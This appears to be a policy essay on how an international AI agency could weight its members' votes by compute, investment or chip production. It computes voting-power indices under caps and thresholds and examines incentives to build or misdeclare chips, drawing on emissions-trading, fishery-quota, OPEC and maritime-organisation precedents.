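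The Banzhaf indices at 80% can be worked out by hand. The ten small states can form 1,024 groups, including the empty one. If the United States and China both vote yes, a proposal passes with any of these groups. If the United States votes yes and China votes no, it passes with the 638 groups that contain at least five small states. The United States is decisive in all 1,662 winning combinations because nothing passes without it. China is decisive in the 386 combinations where it and the United States vote yes and fewer than five small states do. Each small state is decisive in the 126 combinations where it and the United States vote yes, China votes no and exactly four of the other nine small states vote yes.

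These counts add up to 3,308, which gives the United States an index of 50%, China 12% and each small state just under 4%. The ten small states together have 38% of the voting power with 10% of the votes, while China has 12% of the power with 15% of the votes. This is because many different combinations of small states can replace China. If the small states always voted as a bloc, there would be only one such combination, and the indices would be 60% for the United States and 20% each for China and the bloc.

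### A 40% cap

Intelsat capped its largest member at 40% of the votes. Under the same cap, the United States would lose 35 of its 75 percentage points. If the others shared these in proportion to their compute, China would get 21 and the ten small states 14:

| | Before the cap | Share of the excess | After the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | – | 40% |
| China | 15% | 21 points | 36% |
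| Ten small states together | 10% | 14 points | 24% |

With a two-thirds threshold, the United States and China would each have a veto, because the other members would have only 60% of the votes without the United States and 64% without China. Together, the two would have 76%, enough to pass anything. The ten small states would therefore have no voting power, even though their votes would have more than doubled.

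With a simple majority, by contrast, the small states' votes would matter a great deal. The United States could win with five of them and China with six, so the two powers would have to compete for their support. The small states' combined index would be 55%, compared with 28% for the United States and 17% for China.

The cap has a different effect if the other members share the excess equally, as Intelsat's did. Each of the eleven would get about 3.2 percentage points, bringing China to 18% and the small states to a combined 42%. Under a two-thirds majority rule, the United States would keep its veto but China would lose its own. Together they would have 58% and would need three small states to pass a decision, so the small states' combined index would rise from zero to 38%.

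The rule for sharing the excess would decide whether a proposal needed the support of any state other than the United States and China. Negotiators could easily overlook it while discussing the cap. China would prefer to share the excess in proportion, while the smaller members should insist on sharing it equally.

### Square roots and basic votes

Instead of a cap, the founders could give each member votes in proportion to the square root of its compute. This reduces large shares more than small ones:

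| | Share of compute | Square root | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 8.66 | 38.4% |
| China | 15 | 3.87 | 17.2% |
| Ten small states together | 10 × 1 | 10 × 1 | 44.4% |

These shares are close to those under the cap with the excess shared equally. The choice between the two formulas would not change the outcome of any vote requiring a simple majority, two thirds or 80%, because the same groups of members can win under both.

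Square roots have a weakness that the cap doesn't, which is that they reward a group of states for staying separate. If the EU had 5% of the world's compute and voted as one member, the square root would be 2.24. If its 27 members each had an equal part of that 5% and voted separately, their square roots would add up to 11.6, about five times as much. How the remaining 10% is divided matters for the same reason. If it belonged to twenty states instead of ten, the American vote share would fall to 32.5%, and the United States would lose its veto over decisions that need a two-thirds majority, even though it had as many chips as before.

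Basic votes have a more predictable effect. In this twelve-member body, setting aside 20% of votes as basic votes would give each member 1.7% before the other 80% was allocated in proportion to compute. The United States would have 62%, China 14% and the small states 25% between them. The United States could still pass decisions alone by simple majority, but would need the support of China or three small states to reach two thirds.

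A larger pool would reduce the American share further. The share falls below two thirds when the pool exceeds 12.5% of the votes, below half when it exceeds 37.5% and below one third when it exceeds 62.5%. The United States would lose its veto over decisions that need a two-thirds majority only in the last case. A pool of about 5%, like the IMF's, would leave the United States in sole control.

The IMF also raises each country's calculated share to the power of 0.95, which slightly reduces large shares. The same exponent would leave the United States with 72% of an AI agency's votes, still enough to meet a two-thirds threshold alone.

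### Voting power at three thresholds

The following indices are for the United States, China and the ten small states together, in that order:

| Formula | Vote shares (%) | Index at a simple majority (%) | Index at two thirds (%) | Index at 80% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 75 / 15 / 10 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 12 / 38 |
| 20% basic votes | 62 / 14 / 25 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 83 / 2 / 15 | 43 / 39 / 18 |
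| 40% cap, excess in proportion | 40 / 36 / 24 | 28 / 17 / 55 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 48 / 48 / 4 |
| 40% cap, excess shared equally | 40 / 18 / 42 | 70 / 4 / 26 | 36 / 25 / 38 | 19 / 19 / 62 |
| Square roots | 38 / 17 / 44 | 70 / 4 / 26 | 36 / 25 / 38 | 19 / 19 / 62 |

Square-root weights with an 80% threshold would give small states 62% of the voting power. But the index measures only how power is shared, not how hard it is to pass a proposal. Twelve members can split into yes and no voters in 4,096 ways. Under square-root weights, half of these splits pass a proposal at a simple majority, 28% at two thirds and only 9% at 80%. The small states' extra power would therefore mostly be the power to block proposals, which would suit them if the proposal were to approve a dangerous training run, but not if it were to prohibit one.

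The index also doesn't account for rivalry. If the United States and China always opposed each other, then under square-root weighting and a two-thirds threshold, the United States could win with the support of seven of the ten small states, while China would lose even with all ten. Under the cap with the excess shared in proportion, neither could ever win, so the agency would be deadlocked.

### How much the measurements matter

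Under a formula based purely on compute, choosing a different recent estimate often doesn't change the outcome. In Epoch AI's customs data, the United States has 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022. With either 72% or 75% of the votes, it could decide alone under a two-thirds majority rule.

The period covered can still affect the result. Banyan Hill, using the same data, puts the American share of each year's new supply at 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, and higher since then. If votes had been based on each year's new supply, the United States would have needed partners to reach two thirds of the votes through 2024, but not from 2025.

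Older data on the stock of compute are even less reliable. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers 10–20% of the world's capacity, China's share reached about 40% at the start of 2022, which would have been enough to block any decision requiring a two-thirds majority. Pilz and colleagues, who compiled the dataset, are unsure whether the rise was real or came from gaps in their coverage, and they warn that adding a single system can noticeably change the shares.

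China's share depends heavily on the unit. In March 2025, American clusters in that dataset had 850,000 H100-equivalents, Chinese clusters had 110,000 and EU clusters had 50,000, so China had 11% of the total for the three. Its share of the same clusters is 16% when measured by 16-bit speed. The likely reason is older chips, many of which, unlike the H100, don't run faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. Measuring by electrical power makes an even larger difference. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of company-owned compute at about 5% in H100-equivalents and 11.5% in gigawatts.

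These differences hardly matter while the United States can decide alone, but they become important under a 40% cap. The cap fixes the American share, so China's vote depends on how much of the compute outside the United States it holds. If the excess American votes are redistributed to other members in proportion to their compute, China can block a two-thirds majority only if it holds more than 55.6% of that compute.

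| Estimate of compute (US / China / rest) | Votes under the cap (US / China / rest) | China's veto at two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded figures: 75 / 15 / 10 | 40 / 36 / 24 | Yes |
| Haag's figures: 74 / 14 / 12 | 40 / 32.3 / 27.7 | No |
| Epoch AI's customs data: 72 / 10 / 18 | 40 / 21.4 / 38.6 | No |

Rounding Haag's figures is enough to give China a veto. Without the rounding, the United States could in theory outvote China, but only if all ten small states joined it. Under Epoch AI's figures, it would need only seven. The United States and China would also need two small states to reach two thirds together, and the small states' combined index would be 31% instead of zero.

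Unused chips are another problem. Haag cites Chinese press reports from March 2025 that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources were idle. If that were true of all Chinese compute and idle chips didn't count, China's share would fall from 15% to 3.4% and the American share would rise to 85%. The United States could then decide alone even if decisions required 80% of the vote. This is an extreme case, because the reports covered only new facilities and gave 80% as the upper limit.

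Counting machines that aren't used for AI could distort the votes more than any of this. Haag lists 33.4 million installed servers in the United States and 21.2 million in China, many of which are not used for AI. The United States has just under 50% of the servers in the eight countries listed and China has 32%, so the United States could lose its majority under a formula that counted servers.

Counting planned sites would distort the vote shares further. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that a campus planned in Abu Dhabi for 2030 will have 20 million H100-equivalents. If that campus counted now and no other planned sites did, the United Arab Emirates would have about half of the votes.

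### Investment and chip production

Investment data give the United States a large lead over China on every measure, but its size varies widely. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related capital projects, compared with $102 billion for their main Chinese rivals. On those figures alone, the United States would have 88% of the votes and China 12%. Using private AI investment in 2025 instead would give China less than a third of that share.

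Venture capital over a longer period is far more favourable to China. Haag reports the OECD's totals for AI startups from 2012 to 2024:

| | Billions of dollars | Share of the six |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 598 | 58.8% |
| China | 276 | 27.1% |
| European Union | 73 | 7.1% |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 3.8% |
| Canada | 20 | 1.9% |
| Japan | 12 | 1.2% |

If these shares replaced private investment in the equal blend, China's vote share would rise from 16% to 24% and the American share would fall from 59% to 50.6%. The United States would probably lose its majority once the formula included the countries missing from this list. For that to happen, those countries would need to have raised only about $32 billion in total over those thirteen years, and India alone attracted $4.1 billion of private AI investment in 2025.

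Most of the disagreement about weighting votes by chip production is over what to count. If proposals need two thirds of the votes, no member has a veto under the value-added shares, and the largest members' voting power is close to their vote shares. If the EU and the rest of the world each vote as one member, the voting power index is 30% for China, 21% for Taiwan and 19% for the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that Samsung and SK Hynix supply roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. If the agency counted only memory and credited all of that supply to South Korea, South Korea could pass any proposal alone at the same two-thirds threshold.

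Weighting votes by exports would favour trading hubs. According to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade, reported by The Asset, China has 18% of trade in AI-related goods, Taiwan 12%, Hong Kong 11% and Singapore 7%. Hong Kong makes far less than that share of the world's AI hardware, so much of its total is probably goods passing through. If its exports counted as Chinese, China would have 29%, almost the same as its share of value added.

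Founders might try to avoid these problems by basing votes on how many parts of the supply chain each country occupies. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland occupy nine of the recorded positions, but only one is in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position by headquarters and four by location. Switzerland would therefore have nine times as many votes as Vietnam if positions were counted by headquarters, and a quarter as many if they were counted by location.

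### Yardstick or threshold

The choice between compute and private investment matters less than the threshold. Under either formula, the United States could decide alone at a threshold of half or two thirds. Raising the threshold from two thirds to 80% would cut its index under compute from 100% to 50%. Switching to any of the recent estimates of its chips would change the index much less. Under private investment, the United States could still decide alone at 80%, because it has 83% of the total.

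Chip production is the exception, because with 19% of the votes the United States could not decide alone at any of these thresholds and would have no veto at half or two thirds. The choice of measure would clearly matter more to a government choosing between compute and chip production. But the United States is unlikely to accept a formula that gives it fewer votes than China, so the realistic debate is probably about thresholds and caps.

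Negotiators could simplify that argument by first deciding who should be able to block a proposal and then choosing a formula. If they wanted the United States and China each to have a veto, writing it into the treaty would be safer than relying on a 40% cap and a two-thirds threshold, which give China a veto with 15% of the world's compute but not with 14%. If they wanted no member to be able to block a proposal alone, they could keep the cap and set the threshold at 60%. This would work whatever the members' measured shares, although every other member would have to vote together to overrule the United States.

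## Whether votes for compute reward building more of it

The vote shares calculated so far hold each country's chips fixed, but a government that knew the formula could raise its share by getting more chips. This is an objection to any formula based on current compute. Because votes in the agency are valuable, the formula would give states a reason to speed up AI, which the agency was founded to slow.

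The argument that votes for compute reward building more of it is valid, but how much more a state would build depends on the price of a vote, what the state could achieve with it, and how many chips it would have bought anyway.

### The price of a percentage point

If a state has *a* of the world's *C* units of compute, its share *s* is *a*/*C*. Adding one unit increases both *a* and *C*, so the share rises by about (1 − *s*)/*C*. A state that already has most of the compute gains little, because its own compute and the world total grow by similar percentages. To raise its share from *s* to *t*, a state must add *C*(*t* − *s*)/(1 − *t*) units if no other state adds any.

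Stanford HAI estimates the world's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025 at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A state with 1% of that would need about 175,000 more to reach 2%, and a state with 75% would need about 713,000 more to reach 76%. At Scher and colleagues' price of $500,000 for sixteen H100s, or about $31,000 each, this would cost the state with 1% $5.5 billion and the state with 75% $22 billion. The cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would cost slightly less, about $28,000 per H100-equivalent. Buildings and power supplies would cost extra.

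The size of the world's stock of AI compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. To reach 2%, a state with 1% of the stock would need about 163,000 more if the formula counted only those running, or 204,000 more if it counted all those sold.

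These prices assume that nobody else builds. If every state doubled its stock, no share would change, and the world would have spent over $500 billion on another 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Each government would still have a reason to build, because a state that didn't would lose votes.

A state's share also falls whenever its stock of compute grows more slowly than the world's, even if no state is racing for votes. Stanford HAI finds that the world's stock has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. If the rest of the world kept to that rate, a state with 1% would have to add about 393,000 H100-equivalents in a year to stay at 1%. If the United States stopped building for a year and everyone else's stock grew 3.3-fold, the American share would drop from 75% to 48%. Under a formula based on current compute, the first state to slow down would therefore lose votes. That is probably a worse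 fault in an AI agency than rewarding states for buying a few more chips.

### When extra votes are worth buying

Votes are valuable only if they can change a decision. Under pure compute weighting with a two-thirds threshold, the United States decides alone, so a small state that spent $5.5 billion to double its vote share would still have no voting power. Rules that give other members some power, such as caps and higher thresholds, also give them a reason to add compute to gain votes.

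Some of these rules make votes cheaper as well. The following costs are original calculations for the twelve-member body used earlier, in which the United States has 75% of the compute, China 15% and ten small states 1% each:

| Formula | Cost of one more point of the vote for a small state | Cost for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | $5.5 billion | $22 billion |
| 20% basic votes | $6.8 billion | $28 billion |
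| 40% cap, excess shared in proportion | $2.4 billion | Not for sale |
| 40% cap, excess shared equally | $5.9 billion | Not for sale |
| Square roots | $2.9 billion | $35 billion |

A cap removes the reward for the United States, which has the most chips, because its share of the vote would stay at 40% however many it added. But if the other countries split the votes above the cap in proportion to their compute, each chip they buy also brings them some of the votes the United States has lost, and a percentage point of the vote costs them less than half as much. Splitting those votes equally avoids this added reward for buying chips.

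Extra votes are worth most to a state just below a threshold. On Haag's compute figures, a 40% cap with proportional sharing leaves China just short of the votes needed to block a two-thirds majority. It could gain that veto by adding just over 171,000 H100-equivalents, at a cost of about $5.3 billion. In the chambered council, a state with 1.9% of the world's compute could pass the 2% test for about $550 million. Under an 80% threshold, the United States could raise its share from 75% to the 80% needed to decide alone for about $134 billion, if no other state added compute.

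### Companies that would build anyway

The best reply to the objection is that these sums are small compared with what companies already spend on chips. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year. At that rate, they would spend the $22 billion needed to raise the American share by one point in about eleven days. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips used by Google, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times what the United States would have needed for the extra point. Companies buy these chips to sell AI services, and the votes would go to their governments.

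A state may also be unable to buy as many chips as it wants, because demand exceeds supply and TSMC makes almost all the leading chips. While supply is fixed, a government that outbids a cloud company moves compute from one country to another without adding to the world's total. Higher prices would encourage more chip factories in the long run, but a few governments bidding for votes would add little to what companies already pay.

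This reply is more convincing about purchases than about policy. The American government doesn't buy most American chips, but it can tax data centres, delay their permits or order a pause. If each of these steps would reduce its votes, it has another reason not to take them, and companies that oppose a limit have another argument. The effect would be hard to detect, because it would consist of restrictions that a government chose not to impose.

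Votes could also affect how much compute some other states buy. A government with a large state investment fund and cheap electricity might pay for data centres that no company would build. So might a state close to gaining a veto or a seat, or one whose own companies have little use for more chips. The Gulf states seem the most likely to do this, although there is no direct evidence that any government would build data centres to gain votes. If the agency credited compute to the host country, governments could also gain votes by subsidising foreign companies, but the subsidies would often just move data centres that someone would have built anyway.

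### Permits based on past emissions

Governments have run into a similar problem with pollution permits. In an emissions trading scheme, the government limits total emissions and issues permits, which companies can buy and sell. Many schemes give companies some permits free, in proportion to their past emissions. Under "updating", the government keeps replacing the emissions figures with newer ones, so a company that pollutes more today gets more free permits later.

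In *Impact of the allowance allocation on prices and efficiency*, Neuhoff, Grubb and Keats (2005) warned that updating the base period for allocating allowances in the European Union's carbon market would distort how companies ran their plants and what they invested in. Most American schemes had avoided this by fixing the base period for up to thirty years.

Rosendahl's *Incentives and quota prices in an emission trading scheme with updating* works out the effect on prices. Suppose a permit costs €20, and emitting a tonne now brings a company future permits worth €12. Emitting a tonne then costs the company a net €8, so it makes no cut that costs more than €8 a tonne. To keep total emissions within the limit, the permit price has to rise well above the cost of cutting a tonne. In Rosendahl's simulations, the price is probably several times that cost, unless the government auctions a large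 share of the permits or hands them out regardless of recent emissions.

Because the limit fixes total emissions, the companies can't all pollute more. Rosendahl cites an earlier result that updating can achieve the limit at the lowest possible cost if the scheme is closed and every company faces the same rule. *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering* also finds that updating gives companies the same incentives to enter or leave the market as a fixed base year does. The members of an AI agency, however, could all add chips unless the agency limited the total number. A limit on the size of training runs would not be enough, since a state could keep adding chips without exceeding it.

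Updating has had measurable but uneven effects. *Updating Allowance Allocations in Cap-and-Trade* (2017) compares power plants in American states that updated their allocations of nitrogen oxide permits with plants in states that did not. Updating raised the output of efficient gas plants by 5 percentage points of their capacity. Output from coal plants stayed the same or fell slightly.

Thresholds can cause a sharper response. From 2013, a European plant lost half its free permits if it had produced less than half its historical output the previous year. Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, studied 246 plants that make clinker, the main ingredient of cement. In their example, a plant that used to make a million tonnes a year now has customers for only 400,000. If it makes another 100,000 tonnes, it keeps permits worth €2.9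 million and uses up about €0.6 million of them. It therefore profits if it loses less than €2.3 million on the unwanted clinker.

Branger and colleagues estimate that plants made 6.4 million tonnes of excess clinker in 2012 for this reason, or 5% of the EU's output. The response was strongest in countries with weak demand, especially Spain and Greece. Companies exported the surplus, used more clinker in their cement, or moved production from plants well above the threshold to plants just below it. A 2% test for a seat on an AI council would encourage the same behaviour. Countries might lease chips from one another before the count, or run old ones they would otherwise have scrapped.

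### Quotas based on past catches

When companies expect fishing quotas to be based on their current catch, they may fish more before the quotas take effect. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, model a company that expects to get rights in proportion to its current use of a resource. The company would otherwise stop fishing when another tonne brought no profit, but it now continues until its loss on the last tonne equals the value of the extra rights, discounted for the delay and for the chance that the rights never materialise. Expecting a quota can therefore leave fewer fish than having no rules. Costello and Grainger find a large effect of this kind in a simulation of a hypothetical quota market for 4,898 fishing companies on the high seas.

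The same reasoning shows how much votes would subsidize chips. Suppose a government values each percentage point of the vote at $1 billion and thinks the agency has an even chance of being founded. Ignoring the delay, an extra H100-equivalent is worth about $2,900 in expected votes to a state with 1% of the world's compute, which is 9% of its price. For a state with 75%, it is worth about $730, or 2%. The $1 billion is arbitrary, but the small state's subsidy is four times the large state's at any value, provided both value a point equally.

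In *A Tale of Two Clams* (2005), the economist Sylvia Brandt tests for this kind of anticipation in two American fisheries with similar boats and products. From 1985 to 1989, the surf clam industry negotiated over quotas that everyone expected to depend on each boat's past catch. Owners of boats that fished for another clam, the ocean quahog, expected no quotas.

A freeze on licences stopped surf clam owners from adding new boats to the fleet, but they could put idle ones back to work to give those boats a catch record. The median number of active boats rose from 119 to 138. Average productivity fell by 5.5%, compared with 1.2% in the quahog fishery. Once the owners had their quotas, they retired the surplus boats, and the median fell to 56.

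That is only one fishery, and the response may not be common. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee could not recall fleets expanding to win a bigger quota, and thought it would be "pretty risky" (transcript on openparliament.ca). Buying extra chips is less risky than buying an extra boat, because a state that failed to get more votes for them could still use them or rent them out. For the same reason, states would be less likely to retire chips after votes were allocated than the clam fishers were to retire their boats.

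States could therefore start racing to build compute while they are still negotiating an AI agency. The prospect of strict limits might start such a race even if every state had an equal vote. Costello and Grainger cite a study of an area where fishing more than doubled after the government announced a future marine reserve. Tying votes to compute would give states another reason to build.

### A fixed base year

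The simplest remedy is to base votes on the chips each state had on a past date, so that neither building more nor pausing would change a state's votes. Brandt recommends a cut-off date before negotiations begin. In *Allocation and Uncertainty*, Nash makes the same point more generally, arguing that people can't adapt their behaviour to win a race if they don't know what the judges will measure.

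Costello and Grainger doubt that regulators can still find such a date, since companies now expect that governments may allocate rights based on past use. The EU made little effort to find one. It announced its carbon market in 2001 and based the first permits on emissions from 2001 to 2004. An AI agency might do better, because few governments in, say, 2024 can have expected compute to earn votes. But the data are worse for earlier dates, and even China's share in early 2022 is uncertain.

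The date also has to stay fixed, because states that expect the agency to choose a newer base year later have a reason to build now. EU guidelines banned governments from redistributing emissions permits during a trading period in response to how companies behaved in that period, according to Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues, but companies could still expect their current emissions to count in the next one. An AI agency would face strong pressure to update its base year, because old weights soon stop reflecting who has the chips.

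### Inspection and compliance

The agency could instead count only chips that a state had declared and let inspectors see. A state with undeclared chips could then gain votes by declaring them, which costs far less than buying new ones. Once it had declared them all, though, it could gain more votes only by building, so the original incentive would return. The agency could prevent that by capping the number of inspected chips it counts for each state.

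Votes could also depend on whether a state obeyed the rules. *Quota Allocation in International Fisheries* (2009), an OECD working paper, describes bodies that divide fish among states mostly by past catch but can also consider compliance. The bodies for southern bluefin tuna and the north-west Atlantic reduce a member's quota in the years after it catches too much. An AI agency could similarly cut a state's votes for a year after an illegal training run.

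This would deter breaches but would not discourage building, unless building broke a rule. Members would also have to agree on how much compliance should count. The Atlantic tuna commission adopted a long list of criteria, including compliance, but never agreed on how to weight them. The problem is worse in a voting body, because taking votes from one member increases every other member's share. Someone other than the members should therefore decide whether a breach has occurred.

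### Votes for restraint

A more ambitious remedy is to give a state fewer votes the more it builds. Costello and Grainger call the equivalent for emissions permits "reverse-grandfathering". Each company gets a fixed number of permits, minus a deduction for every unit it emits before the scheme begins. With the right deduction, companies that expect the scheme cut their emissions to the ideal level before any law requires it.

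The weakness is that companies can refuse the offer. The most productive ones have the most to lose by cutting back and would get the fewest free permits, so they may ignore the scheme. In an AI agency, the United States would be in that position. The OECD paper similarly concludes that fishing states will cooperate only if each does at least as well as it would alone.

The timber agreement avoids this difficulty by giving producers votes for exports as well as for standing forest. It can reward countries for leaving trees alone because forest is limited and members can measure it, but nobody can count the data centres that a state has chosen not to build. If cancelled projects earned votes, governments could announce large projects just to cancel them. Costello and Grainger describe the same problem with carbon offsets, where a landowner can cut down more trees now to be paid later for cutting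 fewer.

A fixed base year would give the agency a firmer baseline. Each state could start with votes for the chips it had that year, and lose some if its stock then grew faster than the members had agreed. Suppose the limit is 50% growth in a year, and a state with twice as many chips as the limit allows loses half its votes, with other excesses treated in proportion. If American compute grew 3.3-fold in a year while all the others kept to the limit, the United States would fall from 75% of the vote to 58%. It would still have a reason to stay, because it would keep its majority, but it would need other states' support to reach two thirds. This formula would give states a reason to hide chips, whereas votes for compute give them a reason to exaggerate how many they have.

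## Declarations that set both votes and duties

An AI agency that asked states how much compute they had would probably use the answers to set both votes and duties. A state that declared more compute would get more votes, but it would also pay a higher fee, face more inspections and have more of its compute subject to the agency's limits. Some states would be tempted to exaggerate their compute and others to hide some of it, depending largely on the state's size.

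### Which states exaggerate and which conceal

Suppose a state has *c* units of compute and declares *d*. All members together declare *D*, so the state's vote share is *s* = *d*/*D*. Holding all the votes would be worth *v* to the state, and a share *s* is worth *vs*. The state pays *t* in duties on each unit it declares and risks a penalty of (*p*/2)(*d* − *c*)², which is zero for an honest declaration and quadruples when the error doubles. Its payoff is *vs* − *td* − (*p*/2)(*d* − *c*)².

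If the other states' declarations stay the same, declaring one more unit raises the state's share by (1 − *s*)/*D*. The extra votes are worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*D*. The extra unit costs *t* in duties and adds *p*(*d* − *c*) to the penalty. The state does best where the gain equals the cost, so it declares

*d* = *c* + (*v*(1 − *s*)/*D* − *t*)/*p*

It overstates if the votes for one more unit are worth more than the duties on it, and understates if they are worth less. A larger *p* makes the error smaller but doesn't change its direction.

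For example, suppose *D* is 20 million H100-equivalents, *t* is $3,000, and each percentage point of the vote is worth $1 billion, so *v* is $100 billion. If *p* is 5 cents, an error of 40,000 units costs $40 million. These values are arbitrary, except for *D*, the world total.

| | Small state | Dominant state |
|---|---|---|
| True stock (H100-equivalents) | 200,000 | 15,000,000 |
| Share of the total | 1% | 75% |
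| Value of the votes for one more unit | $4,950 | $1,250 |
| Duties on that unit | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Error in the declaration | About 39,000 too many | About 35,000 too few |

States with a share below 1 − *tD*/*v*, which is 40% here, overstate, and those with a larger share understate. China would overstate if it has 15%. If duties rose to $5,000 a unit, every state would understate.

The small state's declaration is about 20% too high, but this only raises its vote share from 1% to 1.2%. The dominant state leaves out 0.2% of its stock, which hardly changes its vote share. But those 35,000 H100s, running for 100 days at a site the agency didn't know about, could train a model with about six times as many operations as were used to train GPT-4. Concealment is therefore more dangerous than overstatement, even when it barely affects the votes.

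Fees alone would not separate large states from small ones in this way. International organisations often divide a fixed budget among their members. If an agency divided a budget of *B* by vote share, a state with vote share *s* would pay *Bs* for votes worth *vs*. If *v* were larger than *B*, as it would be with a $1 billion budget, every state would gain by overstating. Large states have more reason to conceal only because inspections and limits impose a burden on each chip.

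The incentive to understate also depends on the voting rule. If the United States could decide everything alone, extra votes would be worth little to any state, so every state would have a reason to understate. With a 40% cap, extra votes would be worth nothing to the United States, which in the example would leave 60,000 units out of its declaration instead of 35,000.

### Oil reserves and production quotas

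OPEC's members had much to gain from a higher declaration and almost nothing to lose. As Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge* describes, they agreed on production quotas for each country in March 1982. Reserves partly determined these quotas, so a country that reported more oil underground could argue for the right to sell more. Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (2005), by the former OPEC economist Ali Hussain, lists what followed:

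| Country | Year | Increase in reported reserves (billions of barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 26 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1986 | 64 |
| Iran | 1986 | 34 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 28 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 85 |

The total is 237 billion barrels in five years. Some sources give different dates and amounts. For instance, The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991* puts the Saudi increase in 1990. It attributes the increases mainly to the quotas, because the increases were sudden and did not follow any large discoveries.

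The figures then stopped changing. Kuwait reported exactly 96.5 billion barrels every year from 1991 to 2002, although it pumped nearly 8 billion over that period. This would be accurate only if new discoveries and revisions had matched production every year, which Hussain doubts. In 2002 the International Energy Agency published much lower estimates for almost all OPEC producers, according to MEES's *IEA Estimates Of OPEC Members Liquids Reserves Significantly Lower Than OPECs Own* (2002).

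Some OPEC governments may have raised their reserve figures for an innocent reason, to correct cautious estimates left by foreign companies. Oil companies tend to estimate low and revise upwards as they learn more about a field, according to *Revisions May Pace '89 Oil Reserves*, an Oil & Gas Journal article on the industry in general. Tippee (2010), in *OPEC's reserves reflect politics*, accepts that the quotas encourage inflated estimates, but his full title adds that the reserves also reflect "a lot of oil".

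Reserves were also only one influence on quotas. In October 1986, ministers were still arguing on the fifteenth day of a meeting about how to divide an extra 200,000 barrels a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OPEC Splits on Extra Production* (1986). Such a long argument would have been unlikely if a formula had settled the matter. After that year's price crash, Saudi Arabia used its spare capacity to demand a guaranteed quota of about 25%, according to MERIP's *OPEC Since the Gulf War* (1992). By Hussain's dates, Saudi Arabia raised its reported reserves only two years later.

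The quotas probably explain the timing of the revisions better than their size. Oil companies' caution could account for large corrections, but it's less clear why five governments made them in such large steps between 1984 and 1988, soon after the first quotas.

Outsiders still can't settle the question because the countries publish national totals but keep the data for each oil field secret, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Does OPEC really have 80 percent of the world's oil?* points out. A national total of H100-equivalents with no list of data centres would be just as hard to check. Hussain wanted OPEC to correct its figures in 2005, when members were producing near capacity and quotas hardly mattered. An AI agency could similarly collect its first declarations before governments expect votes to depend on them.

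### Ship tonnage, fees and votes

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) bases roughly 85% of total member fees on the registered tonnage of each state's merchant fleet, under the formula in its *Apportionment of Expenses Among Member States* (1991). The rest is a small equal payment and a charge based on what each state pays the United Nations. Liberia's 2025 bill was £5.5 million out of £37.5 million, according to Maritimafrica's *Liberia Settles Fully it 2025 IMO Dues*.

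A larger fleet raises a member's IMO fees but brings no extra votes in the Assembly, so a member that supplied its own figure would have a reason to underreport its tonnage. The 1991 formula avoids this by using tonnage figures from Lloyd's Register of Shipping. States also have commercial reasons to publicise their fleets. For example, LISCR, which runs Liberia's registry, advertises it as the world's largest by tonnage. IMO's *Financial Report and Audited Financial Statements* shows that the IMO collected 99.1% of its fees for 2025, so tonnage-based bills can work when someone other than the payer supplies the data.

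Members can still disagree about which ships belong to them. *United Kingdom Assessments to IMO 1983-1987*, from a British government file, calculates that the UK's 1987 bill would have been £54,137 (22%) higher if it had included ships registered in its dependent territories. Like the 1960 dispute over Liberian ships, this question was about whose ships they were, so independent records would not have settled it.

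The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which sets standards for mapping the seabed, comes closer to what an AI agency would do. It uses a tonnage declaration to set both a member's fees and its votes in elections for the Secretary-General and directors. IHO's *Preparation of the Table of Tonnages* (2025) asks governments to fill in a form every three years and obtains the IMO's figures for reference. Its current table includes these members:

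| Member | Declared tonnage | Shares of the fees | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji | 99,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Angola | 100,000 | 3 | 3 |
| France | 7,844,218 | 15 | 5 |
| Malaysia | 8,008,888 | 16 | 6 |
| China | 97,570,000 | 27 | 6 |

Fiji would gain a vote by declaring another 1,000 tons, but it would also owe one more share of the fees. Malaysia already has the maximum of six votes, so a higher figure could only raise its fees. China has the maximum votes and also pays the maximum fee, so even a fairly large error in its figure would change neither. Similar caps on votes and fees in an AI agency would leave the largest states with little reason to misreport, as long as inspections and limits on training didn't depend on the same figure.

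The IHO also counts warships, at six sevenths of their displacement. Governments report the total tonnage of their warships on a form and don't have to name the ships. An AI agency could accept a single total for military chips, but it would have little to compare the total with.

These votes only elect officials at the IHO, so the stakes are low. The IHO's experience is therefore weak evidence that states would declare honestly when their declarations affected limits on their AI companies.

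### Ways to misstate compute

If the formula counts every working chip at its peak speed, a state could cheaply inflate its declaration by buying old chips that companies were about to scrap, even if it never used them. The agency could prevent this by giving chips less credit as they age, or by excluding the oldest generations.

New chips that sit idle are harder to deal with. A treaty could reasonably exclude them, which on Epoch AI's figures would have removed about a fifth of the compute sold by the end of 2025. But if the treaty counted the chips running on a particular day, a state could switch on its idle ones for that day. The average number running over the year would be harder to manipulate.

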